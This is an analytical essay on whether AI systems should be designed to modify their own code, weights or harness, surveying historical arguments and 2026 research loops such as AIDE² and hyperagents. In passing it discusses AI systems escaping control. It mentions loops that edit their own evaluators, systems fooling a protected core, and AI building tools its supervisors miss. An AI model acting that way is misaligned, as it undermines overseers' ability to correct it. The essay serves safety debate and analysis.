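# Should AI design avoid self-modification? The record of systems that rewrote their own code

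## What self-modification means and what the dispute is about

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to the code, prompts, memory or weights that determine its later behaviour. The idea is nearly as old as the field. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion". In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat worked on EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. Most current examples are agents built on language models, some of which edit their own source code.

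Researchers disagree about how much work on self-modifying AI is worth doing. Some would give it a low priority because self-modifying systems have seldom produced good results. Others reply that the early systems failed because computers were bad at writing programs, and that language models have changed this. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because "self-modification" also covers many things that neither side objects to.

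### Every learning system alters itself

In the widest sense, self-modification includes all learning. A spam filter that adjusts its weights whenever someone flags a message changes its later behaviour, as did Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its play based on its results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes programs of that period as advanced learning systems rather than self-improving ones, because their learning algorithm stayed fixed. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) similarly acknowledges that all learning changes behaviour, but reserves the term "self-programming" for systems that compose new executable programs out of the actions available to them, which excludes tuning a parameter inside an existing program. Advice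 to avoid self-modification in the widest sense would rule out machine learning altogether, which the sceptics do not propose.

A system can also do better without modifying itself at all. A language model may reason for longer, or draw twenty answers and keep the most common one. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, separate such gains from learning by asking whether the model's state has changed. Extra computation typically leaves nothing behind once the answer is out, whereas learning leaves altered weights, prompts or memory. (Programmers use "self-modifying code" for something narrower again: a running program that overwrites its own instructions, as the Linux kernel does to suit the processor it finds. That trick has little to do with the dispute.)

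So the useful question is which part of itself a system changes. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time *t* as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ stands for the weights of the base model, the trained language model inside the agent. Σ stands for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around that model, which they call the scaffold and many others call the harness. Only lasting changes to θ or Σ count as self-modification. The agent also has a working state, such as a half-finished plan, but changes to it do not count because the agent discards it when the task ends.

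The pair is a good inventory, though it does not show how near a change comes to the machinery that makes changes. For that it helps to put the parts in order:

1. Stored facts and memory. One system called Memento freezes the base model and adapts only a bank of past cases.
2. Prompts, the standing instructions that the base model receives with every task.
3. Harness code, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and decides when to stop. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard edits at this level as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, since the agent can open and edit the files like anyone else.
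4. The weights of the base model, which a system can update by training on data or rewards that it generated.
5. The improver, the part of the system that proposes changes.
6. The evaluator, meaning the tests, score or judge by which the system assesses a proposed change.

The order of these levels matches the direction of research. *Dalek* (2026) traces the object of optimisation from prompts through structured context, workflows and harness code to the code of the optimiser. The order does not rank the levels by effect size, because new weights can change behaviour far more than a small edit to the improver. The levels also overlap. When the same base model both does the tasks and proposes the changes, retraining it changes the improver too.

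Thórisson and colleagues had a coarser ladder with three levels. A level-one system composes programs from a fixed set of basic actions, a level-two system can also invent new basic actions, and a level-three system can change the principles by which it does either. They added that the regress has to stop somewhere. In practice a system that edits its improver still leaves something in place, if only the rule that decides which edits to keep. (The limiting case is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical design in which every component is open to rewriting, on condition that the machine first proves the rewrite worthwhile.)

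### The loop, and three cases that look alike

Most of these systems run a version of the same loop. *Reglos* (2026), which describes a personal memory agent, is a convenient example.

1. There is a current system. In this example it is the harness code that manages what the agent remembers about each user.
2. The improver proposes a change. Here a coding agent works from the users' records and writes a patch.
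3. The evaluator assesses the proposal. A critic, built on a model from a different family, reviews every patch.
4. A promotion rule decides whether the changed version replaces the current one.
5. The next round starts from whichever version survived.

The developers then test the accepted harness on users the loop has not seen. These users' tasks are held out, meaning they played no part in choosing which changes to keep.

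*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares recent agents and finds that they differ mainly in what they rewrite. Their promotion rules admit a rewrite either when the model judges it useful or when a single overall score rises. Some systems also keep an archive of past versions from which later ones can branch, so one bad change need not end the search. Under any of these rules, "better" means better according to the evaluator, and Chen and colleagues build that dependence into their definition of self-improvement.

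In each round, the improver, I, reads the current system, S, and produces a candidate, S′, which replaces S if it passes a check. Three quite different cases fit this description.

In one case, S is a program other than the improver. The improver modifies S repeatedly but never changes its own code, so it is a fixed improver. Ordinary optimising compilers and systems that search for faster algorithms are examples.

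In another, S is the code that the agent uses for its own tasks, while I stays the same throughout. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* introduces one such system, Recuris. It rewrites the layer that controls the agent's memory, so the agent gets better at its job, but the base model and the improvement procedure stay fixed.

In the remaining case, the improver I is part of S, so it may differ between round one and round ten. *Dalek* cites the program STOP as a minimal form of this. STOP's improver optimises an input program against a numerical measure of success and then receives itself as the input, without changing the model weights.

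Recursive self-improvement in the full sense requires the improver itself to change, in a loop where the changes that are kept help the system make further improvements. Published papers use the label more loosely. *Reglos* adopts a definition that requires the loop's changes to persist and to "alter later improvement", and it classes its own system under that definition. The second condition is hard to meet. A better memory harness serves users better, but it doesn't obviously help a coding agent write the next patch. Coding agents that edit themselves are harder to classify, because they use the same code for programming tasks and for editing themselves. Becoming a better programmer may well make an agent better at editing itself, but it may not, since fixing bugs in other people's software is a different job from redesigning an agent.

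### A compiler that compiles itself

Suppose someone writes an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine code. Its optimisations cut running time by 20%. An ordinary compiler produces the first copy, which takes 100 seconds to compile the optimising compiler's own source.

Given that source, the compiler produces a second copy that does the same work in 80 seconds. This is self-improvement by any everyday standard, but further rounds don't reduce the time to 64 seconds and then 51. The second copy comes from the same source as the first, so it applies the same optimisations and gives the same output for the same input. When it compiles the source again, it produces another 80-second copy, identical to itself.

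Compiler engineers rely on this. GCC is a widely used free compiler, and its *Makefile Targets* describes a three-stage build. The machine's existing compiler compiles GCC, the result compiles GCC again, and that second result compiles it a third time. In theory the last two builds should match, and a standard command checks this. A mismatch would be a sign of a bug.

The 20% is realistic too. LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler, publishes instructions for tuning Clang using data from its own runs, and reports that users have seen compile times fall by about that much. The engineer builds Clang, uses it to build a second Clang with added counters, runs the second on typical work (such as compiling Clang) and uses the counts in a final build. Here, data from the program's own runs does guide the improvement. But the counts only affect where the existing optimiser is applied most heavily.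 They add no new optimisations, and repeating the process on the same workload should produce much the same counts.

The compiler can gain a second time only if the first gain helps it search for improvements. If it had a fixed time to search for optimisations, the faster copy could try 25% more candidates and might find one that the slower copy missed.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared the self-optimising compiler to a man who buys a single bond. The man earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he had started with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would have grown by 4% a year, to about $148,000 after ten years. Yudkowsky's test for telling the two cases apart is to change the accumulated quantity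 and see whether the growth rate changes. He applied it to the claim that chip-making was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. If Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old machines, he guessed, the doubling time of computing power would slip from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on such hardware. The test is still a good one, and under it, recursion is a matter of degree. A man who reinvests a tenth of a percent of his earnings does have a feedback loop, but its effect would take a very long time to become noticeable.

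A system that improves its own ability to improve does not necessarily accelerate. The Alignment Forum's entry on *recursive self improvement* contrasts an agent that merely improves itself, in linear steps, with one that improves its ability to improve, where each step yields "exponentially more". But Yudkowsky conceded in the discussion under his post that a process can feed on its own output and still stall more or less for ever if that output is flat or bounded.

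### Three versions of the thesis

The advice to avoid self-modification in AI design can mean at least three things.

The research-priority version, which is the main subject of what follows, is that the effort would achieve more elsewhere. Someone who accepts it can grant that some self-modifying systems work and still expect more from putting the same money and people into better base models, better tools or fixed improvers. Thórisson and colleagues made arguments that support both sides. They argued that a self-programming system without strong principles to guide it is worse off than an ordinary one, because its performance can go wrong in more ways. But they also thought hand-written systems were unlikely to reach human-level general intelligence, because a system that must cope with a wide range of situations has to be able to change itself deeply. On their account, a lot depends on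 how good the guidance is. They were writing in 2012, before language models could propose plausible edits to a program.

The architectural version is that designers should keep the improver fixed and outside the loop. Its supporters can still be enthusiastic about automatic program improvement, and Recuris is one design that fits. The case for it is partly about good engineering practice. Thórisson and colleagues expected each further level of self-programming to add flexibility but reduce stability and make the system harder to analyse. A fixed improver is different from a fixed evaluator, though. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026, and found that nearly all study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. The improver itself can change in such a system.

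The safety version of the argument is that AI design should avoid self-modification because of the risk, whatever the returns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement could bring enormous good but might also make humans more likely to lose control of AI systems. If systems can build their own successors, the methods for securing, monitoring and shaping them matter much more. Chen and colleagues see the safety stakes as concentrated more narrowly, in loops that run without human review and also modify their own evaluators.

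Evidence for one version need not support the others and sometimes counts against them. If agents that rewrite their own improvers beat every alternative on the same budget, the research-priority version would be hard to defend, and the safety version would have a stronger case than it has now. A long run of failures would do roughly the opposite. The architectural version could hold in either case, since a designer may reasonably give up some performance for a system that is easier to analyse. But it offers limited assurance of safety, because a fixed improver can still produce a dangerous program.

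## The case for giving self-modification a low priority

There are five main arguments for giving self-modification a low priority. They come from AI researchers, forum writers worried about safety, and critics of the current excitement about self-improving AI, who mostly weren't talking to each other. A reader can reject one argument and keep the rest, and the five don't all support the same version of the thesis.

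### The long run of disappointments

The oldest argument is that past attempts at self-improvement failed, so future ones probably will too. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) described the attempts since then as a "consistent failure". Programs that learned from experience could learn only within an area their designers had marked out, and more general programs "learned" only when somebody reprogrammed them. The systems that came closest, including Lenat's, stopped making progress, and Lenat published his own explanation of why. Many AI and cognitive scientists concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the bootstrap fallacy.

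Hall reports a mechanism that makes this induction more persuasive. Every learning system has an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions about the patterns it is likely to meet. Strong assumptions make learning fast, but they narrow what the system can learn and make it more likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution. Weak assumptions keep the system general but make it too slow for sizable problems. If this is right, there is a limit to how far any usable self-improving program can improve.

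Hall didn't accept the conclusion. He argued that science as a whole keeps extending what it can learn, with no upper bound in sight, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could emulate a scientific community. He thought the failures showed only what happens below some threshold of ability. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-improvement is impossible, but it was a weaker argument for funding the work in 2007, when no machine was anywhere near the threshold.

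The forum writer rwallace made a different inductive argument in *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* ("foom" is slang for a runaway intelligence explosion). Chess programs gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubles, and rwallace collected other fields in which each step up in capability takes a doubling of effort. Some of these fields already use their own output to improve their work, since programmers write programming tools and engineers design chips on computers. rwallace argued that if such feedback were powerful, it should somewhere have produced sustained growth faster than exponential, and it hadn't. One commenter suspected that rwallace had picked examples to fit, which rwallace denied. Another pointed out that new algorithms can bring progress much faster than the trend predicts. Factoring the 129-digit number known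 as RSA-129 was expected to take centuries even with steadily improving hardware, but better algorithms did it far sooner. rwallace's argument is also only against explosions, and steady exponential growth would still be an excellent result for a research programme.

The direct reply to the induction is that programs are no longer bad at writing programs, as the early ones were. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reported that an agent editing its own code raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of real software-repair tasks. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, calls using AI to improve AI a longstanding practice. It quotes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

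Those results make it hard to maintain that self-modification never works. But the sceptic's claim was that it gave little that ordinary engineering did not, and we can't infer from a rise from 17% to 53% what the same effort would have achieved by other means. The past record is therefore still some reason to give self-modification a low research priority. It isn't a reason to avoid self-modification on safety grounds, because a long record of failure would suggest that the danger is smaller.

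### When the part that makes repairs breaks

People who argue on forums for AI that cannot rewrite itself often start by saying that self-modification is fragile. If a system makes a bad edit to its own improver, every later proposal comes from the damaged improver, and the system may also lose the ability to detect the fault. A fixed improver that writes a bad sorting routine is still intact and can write a replacement.

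Suppose each edit an improver makes to itself has a 2% chance of breaking it in a way that nobody detects. About 36% of such systems (0.98^50) would still be intact after 50 edits, and about 13% after 100. A fixed improver with the same error rate would produce an average of one bad program in 50, leaving the other 49 unaffected.

The 2% is made up, and the calculation assumes that edits fail independently, at a constant rate, with no later edit repairing an earlier one. The constant rate may be too optimistic. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes errors that do no visible harm at first and are very hard to detect, so they could build up over generations, like mutations, until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down altogether. In that case, the risk per edit would rise with each generation.

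Engineers usually deal with bad edits by keeping old versions and going back to one. An archive lets a self-modifying system do the same. This works well when somebody notices the failure, even fifty edits late, although the work done since is lost. But the calculation concerns failures that nobody notices, and tests have to catch those. If tests caught nine in ten of the edits that break the improver, the rate of undetected failures would fall to 0.2% per edit, and about 90% of systems would survive 50 edits. After 500 edits, the figure would be back down to 37%. Halving the share of bad edits that the tests miss roughly doubles the number of edits a system can be expected to survive.

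Designers can also protect a core by putting the tests, the archive and the rollback command where the system has no permission to edit them. Yampolskiy left open whether a self-improving system needs parts that never change, such as its goals and its verification module. He compared them to the stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes several current loops that leave the base model frozen and edit only what surrounds it. In one of them, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that pass held-out benchmarks.

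A protected core is a good reply to the fragility argument, but anyone who builds one accepts part of that argument by agreeing that some parts of a system should be off limits to that system. The system may still be able to fool a core that it cannot edit. So fragility mostly supports the architectural version, and it is a stronger reason to keep the evaluator outside the loop than to keep the improver outside. It supports the research-priority version much less, because backups and access permissions are easy to add and software teams use them anyway.

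### What it costs to check a change

A change to a sorting routine requires tests of sorting, but a change to how a general agent plans could affect everything the agent does, so in principle someone has to test everything. Yampolskiy called this difficulty the "multidimensionality of optimization": a change to a general system makes it better in some areas and worse in others, and it isn't obvious how to compare a version that is better at chess with one that is better at poker.

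The number of test runs needed grows quickly with the range of work a system does. If a developer wants to test each edit 100 times on each kind of work and expects the improver to propose 50 edits, a single-purpose program needs 5,000 runs and an agent with twenty kinds of work needs 100,000. Even then, each set of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one task in a thousand, and some of those missed faults are the undetected breakages discussed in the fragility argument.

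Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raised a more basic difficulty in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). He asked how anyone knows what counts as "better". He suggested that each AI in the sequence might also have to refine the definition, and that its descendants might then look very different after a few generations. In his view, this also shows how hard it is to start such a process. Yampolskiy reports a related worry from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that the top-level structures that steer the process have nothing above them to judge whether a change to them was good.

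Much of this testing would be needed even without self-modification. A company that trains a new base model also has to test it on everything, whether people or programs designed the changes. Developers can reduce the work by running quick tests first and saving the full set for candidates that pass. They can also keep both the chess-playing and poker-playing versions in an archive, so that no single version has to be better at everything.

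The improver is harder to test. To learn whether an edit has made it better at improving things, someone has to let it propose improvements and then test each one. If a fair trial takes twenty proposals, and each proposal needs the 2,000 runs of the agent above, then assessing a single edit to the improver takes 40,000 runs. This is a good argument for the research-priority version when the aim is full recursive self-improvement. It is much weaker against an agent that edits its harness to do its ordinary job better, because one round of tests is enough to assess each edit.

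### What rewriting cannot supply

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) describes Chinese researchers who are exploring what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans". In the article, the computer scientist Peter Bentley called the idea "nonsense". He said that self-improving systems have existed for decades, and that improvement also depends on better training, better hardware and exhaustive tests in the real world. Rewriting its own code gives an agent none of these. Even with a perfect program for scheduling experiments, it might still have to wait six weeks for each result.

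How much this matters depends on how much of the work the missing inputs account for. Rwallace appealed to a general form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job gets faster by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). The gain is about 5% when *p* is 5%, but the job goes twice as fast when *p* is half and twenty times as fast when *p* is 95%. So the objection is strong if writing and revising code is a small share of the work of improving AI, and fairly weak if it is most of that work. A mathematician among the commenters objected that breakthroughs in his own field often removed the major part of a problem. Rwallace answered that there is always a larger problem of which the solved one was only a small part. The mathematician called that a moving goalpost, and he had a point, because any advance looks minor compared with a large enough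 problem.

Yampolskiy reports Matt Mahoney's mathematical version of the argument. If a program rewrites itself repeatedly with no outside input, anyone who has the first version and the number *n* can reproduce the *n*th version by running the process. The *n*th version therefore contains no more information than the first version plus the roughly log₂ *n* bits needed to write down *n*. A million rounds of rewriting would add at most about twenty bits.

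The bound matters less than it seems to, because it measures only information and leaves out computing time. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program could in principle work out a perfect strategy from them alone, so that strategy contains hardly any more information than the rules. It would still help a chess player enormously. Practical agents also aren't sealed, because they read test results and error messages, which add information that the first version didn't have.

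The quality of that outside signal then becomes the problem. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) likens a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He argues that recursion needs varied input, but the agents in an AI swarm all have the same training. He attributes many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers a machine can check, and sees no reason to assume equal progress in the other skills that AI research requires.

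The reply is that a self-modifying system can obtain some of its inputs itself. It can run experiments, gather data and retrain its weights, and a better improver may learn more from each experiment. The supply of inputs would still limit how fast the system could improve. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop by which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

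Neither forecast settles where research money should go, because a loop can be worth funding even if it falls far short of sustaining itself. Bentley's objection is more relevant. If training, hardware and testing are the bottleneck, the next dollar should go to them, which supports giving self-modification a low priority. It doesn't support keeping the improver fixed, since a fixed improver would face the same bottleneck.

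### AI that cannot rewrite itself

The remaining argument starts from the trade-off that Thórisson and colleagues described, in which a system gains flexibility but becomes less stable and harder to analyze. After a rewrite, the program that is running is no longer the one an engineer studied. Yampolskiy points out that a mathematical proof of safety applies only to the source code it describes, so each rewrite needs a new proof, although he suspects that a small change would be easier to re-prove than a new program. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, goes further and argues that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out.

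As a partial remedy, Thórisson and colleagues wanted self-programming systems to consist of very small building blocks with plain meanings, so that a system could model its own workings. They also pointed out that hand-written systems are likely to fail unpredictably once their surroundings differ from what the designers expected. The argument is also weaker against current agents that edit their harness than against systems that retrain themselves. The harness is usually ordinary code, so a person can read an edit to it line by line, which nobody can do with a change to billions of weights.

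Some people have gone further and proposed AI with no access to its own code. In a version discussed on a forum, the system could report a bug in itself but couldn't fix it, and it would improve by adding to a store of useful reasoning methods. Critics replied that a rich enough store of methods is itself a program, or that the AI could write a second program and run that. Defenders compared the AI to a web page, which can run any calculation but can't replace the browser. Critics answered that web pages already get people to install things.

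Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* sets out the proposal most carefully (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI safety). It describes a scenario in which the first really powerful AI runs on algorithms that people understand, perhaps on a very large computing cluster. Its builders monitor it continuously and don't let it modify or improve itself to any great extent. This would make large classes of safety problems much simpler, including how to keep a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself. The builders would give up whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, less careful competitors will reach that capability first.

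Arbital also warns that good intentions aren't enough to keep a system from improving itself. Humans can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic well, so they invented calculators. An AI that would prefer to think differently might likewise build itself tools, and its supervisors might not catch every case.

A commenter on the Arbital article argued that using AI systems to help design AI systems is the same thing as self-modification. If people can control an AI that doesn't improve itself, the commenter added, it isn't clear why letting it work on its successor should make control harder. The commenter thought the proposal amounted to building inefficient AI on purpose and persuading everyone else to do the same, which would be hopeless unless the world came to see the situation as extraordinarily dire. Another participant replied that the scenario matters if a well-resourced organisation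 can reach powerful AI with known algorithms before self-improvement gives its rivals much of an advantage.

These arguments support the architectural version directly, and they support the safety version for anyone who thinks that control depends on understanding. The safety version has also entered the public policy debate. Yoshua Bengio, a recipient of the 2018 Turing Award, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement because it could take AI beyond meaningful human oversight, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Bentley ends up on the same side but doesn't expect such self-improvement to work.

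A ban on self-modifying systems would also miss much of what worries Bengio. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a network of AI agents, human researchers and automated evaluators can achieve recursive improvement without any single AI rewriting itself. The ban would allow an AI to design its successor as long as it left its own code unchanged.

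## The case for building systems that improve themselves

The best-known argument for building self-improving systems concerns a machine that designs its successor, whether or not it modifies its own code. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research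 Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, reprints this argument.

Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage from that year by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky wrote that to improve itself, a program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no inherent reason why a machine couldn't have both. But the programs of the time, he wrote, were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs were smart enough to improve themselves, he expected a "rapid evolutionary process". Yampolskiy quotes a similar idea from John von Neumann, who described a critical size below which the process of machines building machines degenerates and above which each machine can build others more complex than itself.

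Good's conclusion needs a further premise, because even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements may get smaller and smaller. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable. If every later generation also gains 10%, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. If each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

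The time each generation takes also matters. Ten generations of 10% gains multiply capability by 2.6. If each generation takes twice as long to design as the one before, all ten together take over a thousand times as long as the first. Good gave a reason to expect a feedback loop, but its strength is an empirical question.

### What a seed AI needs

Some early researchers hoped that self-improvement would be an easier way to build AI. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program like a child's mind, which might need very little mechanism, and then educating it. Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI" sounds similar but requires much more. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, he said he had invented the term, and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" something.

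Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gave a fuller answer. An ordinary learning system can adjust its parameters without representing what any of them is for. A seed AI would have to know how its parts contribute to the whole, and Yudkowsky divided this understanding into four stages:

1. The AI can transform code without changing the underlying algorithm, as an optimising compiler does.
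2. It can change an algorithm in the light of what the code is for. For example, it grasps what two versions of the same data structure have in common when they store their contents differently.
3. It can connect a simple measure of its own usefulness, such as how fast it retrieves a concept, to particular algorithms. It could then invent and test replacements.
4. It understands how its parts together produce intelligence, and can invent a new process that adds to the whole.

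In 2002 Yudkowsky thought the second stage was out of reach. Current coding agents routinely handle examples like his, and agents that rewrite their own search procedures and test the results are doing something like the third stage. But he warned that an AI that can invent new algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers would.

He also distinguished weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays roughly constant, from strong self-improvement, in which the improver also becomes more intelligent. His example of the weak kind is human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but human brains have hardly changed. Even in the strong kind, one improvement may lead to a second and then stop. If the AI has taken over the work of improving only a few small components of itself, the effect will be small compared with the programmers' own work.

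Yudkowsky was therefore less optimistic about the early stages than the term "seed AI" might suggest. He expected programmers to do most of the work at first, while the AI worked on small parts of itself against clear measures that they supplied. Recursive self-improvement, he wrote, is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". In 2002 this was a reason to work on the intelligent core first and on self-modification only once that core was capable, which is close to what the sceptics recommend.

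### Weak proposers and the old record

A system that improves itself by proposing changes and keeping the good ones depends heavily on how often its proposals are good. Advocates today attribute the long run of disappointments to early systems that were bad at proposing changes, and they think language models are capable enough to do it well.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of AIDE² in which an outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days. The loop accepted seven of them, or about one in fourteen. Two further runs accepted two and four. If only one proposal in 10,000 had been good enough, the loop would have needed more than two years to find each improvement at the same pace of about twelve proposals a day. Its developers would probably have concluded that self-improvement doesn't work, although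 only the quality of the proposals would have been different.

Minsky said in 1966 that the programs weren't good enough yet, so this is more than an excuse made after the event. The record also contains less evidence than it seems to. Yudkowsky complained that the field had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis and hardly reused its design. He guessed that this was because the source code wasn't open and the program was far too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

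Still, appealing to a threshold can excuse any number of failures if nobody says where the threshold lies. The reply also depends on poor proposals having been the main obstacle, but the obstacle might have been poor tests or a design that allowed too few kinds of change. An experiment could help separate these explanations by running a weaker and a better language model in the same loop, with the same tests and budget. If poor proposals were the obstacle, the better model should keep finding improvements after the weaker one has stalled.

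Better proposers help every kind of automated improvement, which is a larger difficulty for the advocates. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, benefits from better language models without rewriting itself. So the weak-proposer reply removes an objection to self-modification, but gives no reason to prefer it to a fixed improver.

### An agent is also a program

One argument does favour self-modification in particular: an agent's harness is ordinary code. If an agent can improve any program whose performance it can measure, then excluding its own program needs a reason. Srikanth and colleagues express the idea in two parallel formulas, which in simplified notation look like this:

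xᵢ = a(X, r(X))

aₖ = o(A, g(A))

In the first procedure, the research agent *a* reads its earlier solutions to a task, *X*, along with their scores, *r*, and proposes a new solution. In the second, an outer agent *o* reads the earlier research agents, *A*, along with their grades, *g*, and proposes a new agent. An agent's grade is the average score of its solutions on data the agent was not shown. The two procedures have the same form, except that the "solution" in the second is an agent.

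The sceptics do have reasons for excluding self-modification besides the work of checking changes. An agent's grades are noisy because both its search and the scoring of its solutions vary from run to run. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search, since later rewrites build on it. The rewritten agents are also hard to interpret. The final agent in their main run had a rule to stop it from choosing solutions that scored high by luck, but when they replayed the rule on other tasks, they found it had never changed a choice. Writing code and installing it are also separate permissions, so a company can let an agent draft changes to its own harness and have an engineer decide which ones to install.

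Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that a fixed improver can improve a system only within the limits of the improver's own design. A second fixed program that improves the first would have the same problem, as would any further program added above it. They propose instead a hyperagent, a single editable program that contains both the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes.

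A fixed improver may be less limiting than this suggests, because one that can write any Python program can in principle write any design, though it may be very unlikely to find some of them. On a coding benchmark, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-editing agent that gets its instructions for self-improvement from a fixed, handwritten procedure. The hyperagents did better in other work, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, where the older system struggled unless people customised it. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues held constant the base model, the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

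They say coding differs from other work because getting better at programming may help an agent edit itself, while getting better at writing poems probably won't.

Even among coding agents, the most skilled may not have the most potential for self-improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's potential for self-improvement from the combined performance of its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50% on a benchmark and its descendants average 48%, while another scores 45% and its descendants average 55%. The second agent is a worse programmer but a better starting point for further improvement, which may be why the machine's designers chose this measure. Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents improved their methods of self-improvement, but they say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

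### Harder research and hand-designed parts

Another argument is that agents able to improve the research process might offset the rising cost of human research. Srikanth and colleagues point to a long-standing trend of diminishing returns on cumulative research and development spending. AI agents already make the products of research more efficient, but if the process stays the same, further progress takes more and more human effort.

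Suppose each improvement is 20% harder to find than the last. After ten improvements, a research team whose productivity stays the same will need 6.2 times as long to find the next one as it took to find the first. If each improvement also makes the team 10% more productive, it will need only 2.4 times as long. Progress still slows, but much less. Progress would speed up only if each improvement raised productivity by more than 20%.

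The best agent from AIDE²'s main run matched or beat a production agent on four held-out benchmarks. People at Weco AI, which also built AIDE², had spent two years developing that production agent. This is good evidence that a loop can do some of the work of expert engineers. The run took eight days, but it relied on those two years of development, because the production agent served as the outer agent and proposed the rewrites. Improvements also became rarer during the run, with two in the first six steps and five in the next 79, although seven improvements are too few to establish a trend.

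*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) argues from the history of machine learning, in which learned parts have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to train the whole system, and the trained systems worked better and applied to more tasks. Automated searches later found network designs that beat human ones on standard image benchmarks.

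Clune expected the same to happen to learning systems themselves. He argued that the usual approach requires people to discover perhaps hundreds of building blocks and then combine them into one enormously complex machine. An "AI-generating algorithm" would instead learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. He added that this is the only approach we can be sure will work, because Darwinian evolution has already produced human intelligence.

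These examples support automation more clearly than self-modification. People designed the algorithms that learned to recognize images and the searches that found better networks, and those algorithms did not rewrite themselves. Evolution doesn't clearly support self-modification either, because Yudkowsky classed it as an external process of roughly constant character that acts on a changing pool of genes. It also used what Clune called "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success doesn't show that a laboratory would have enough computing power to do the same.

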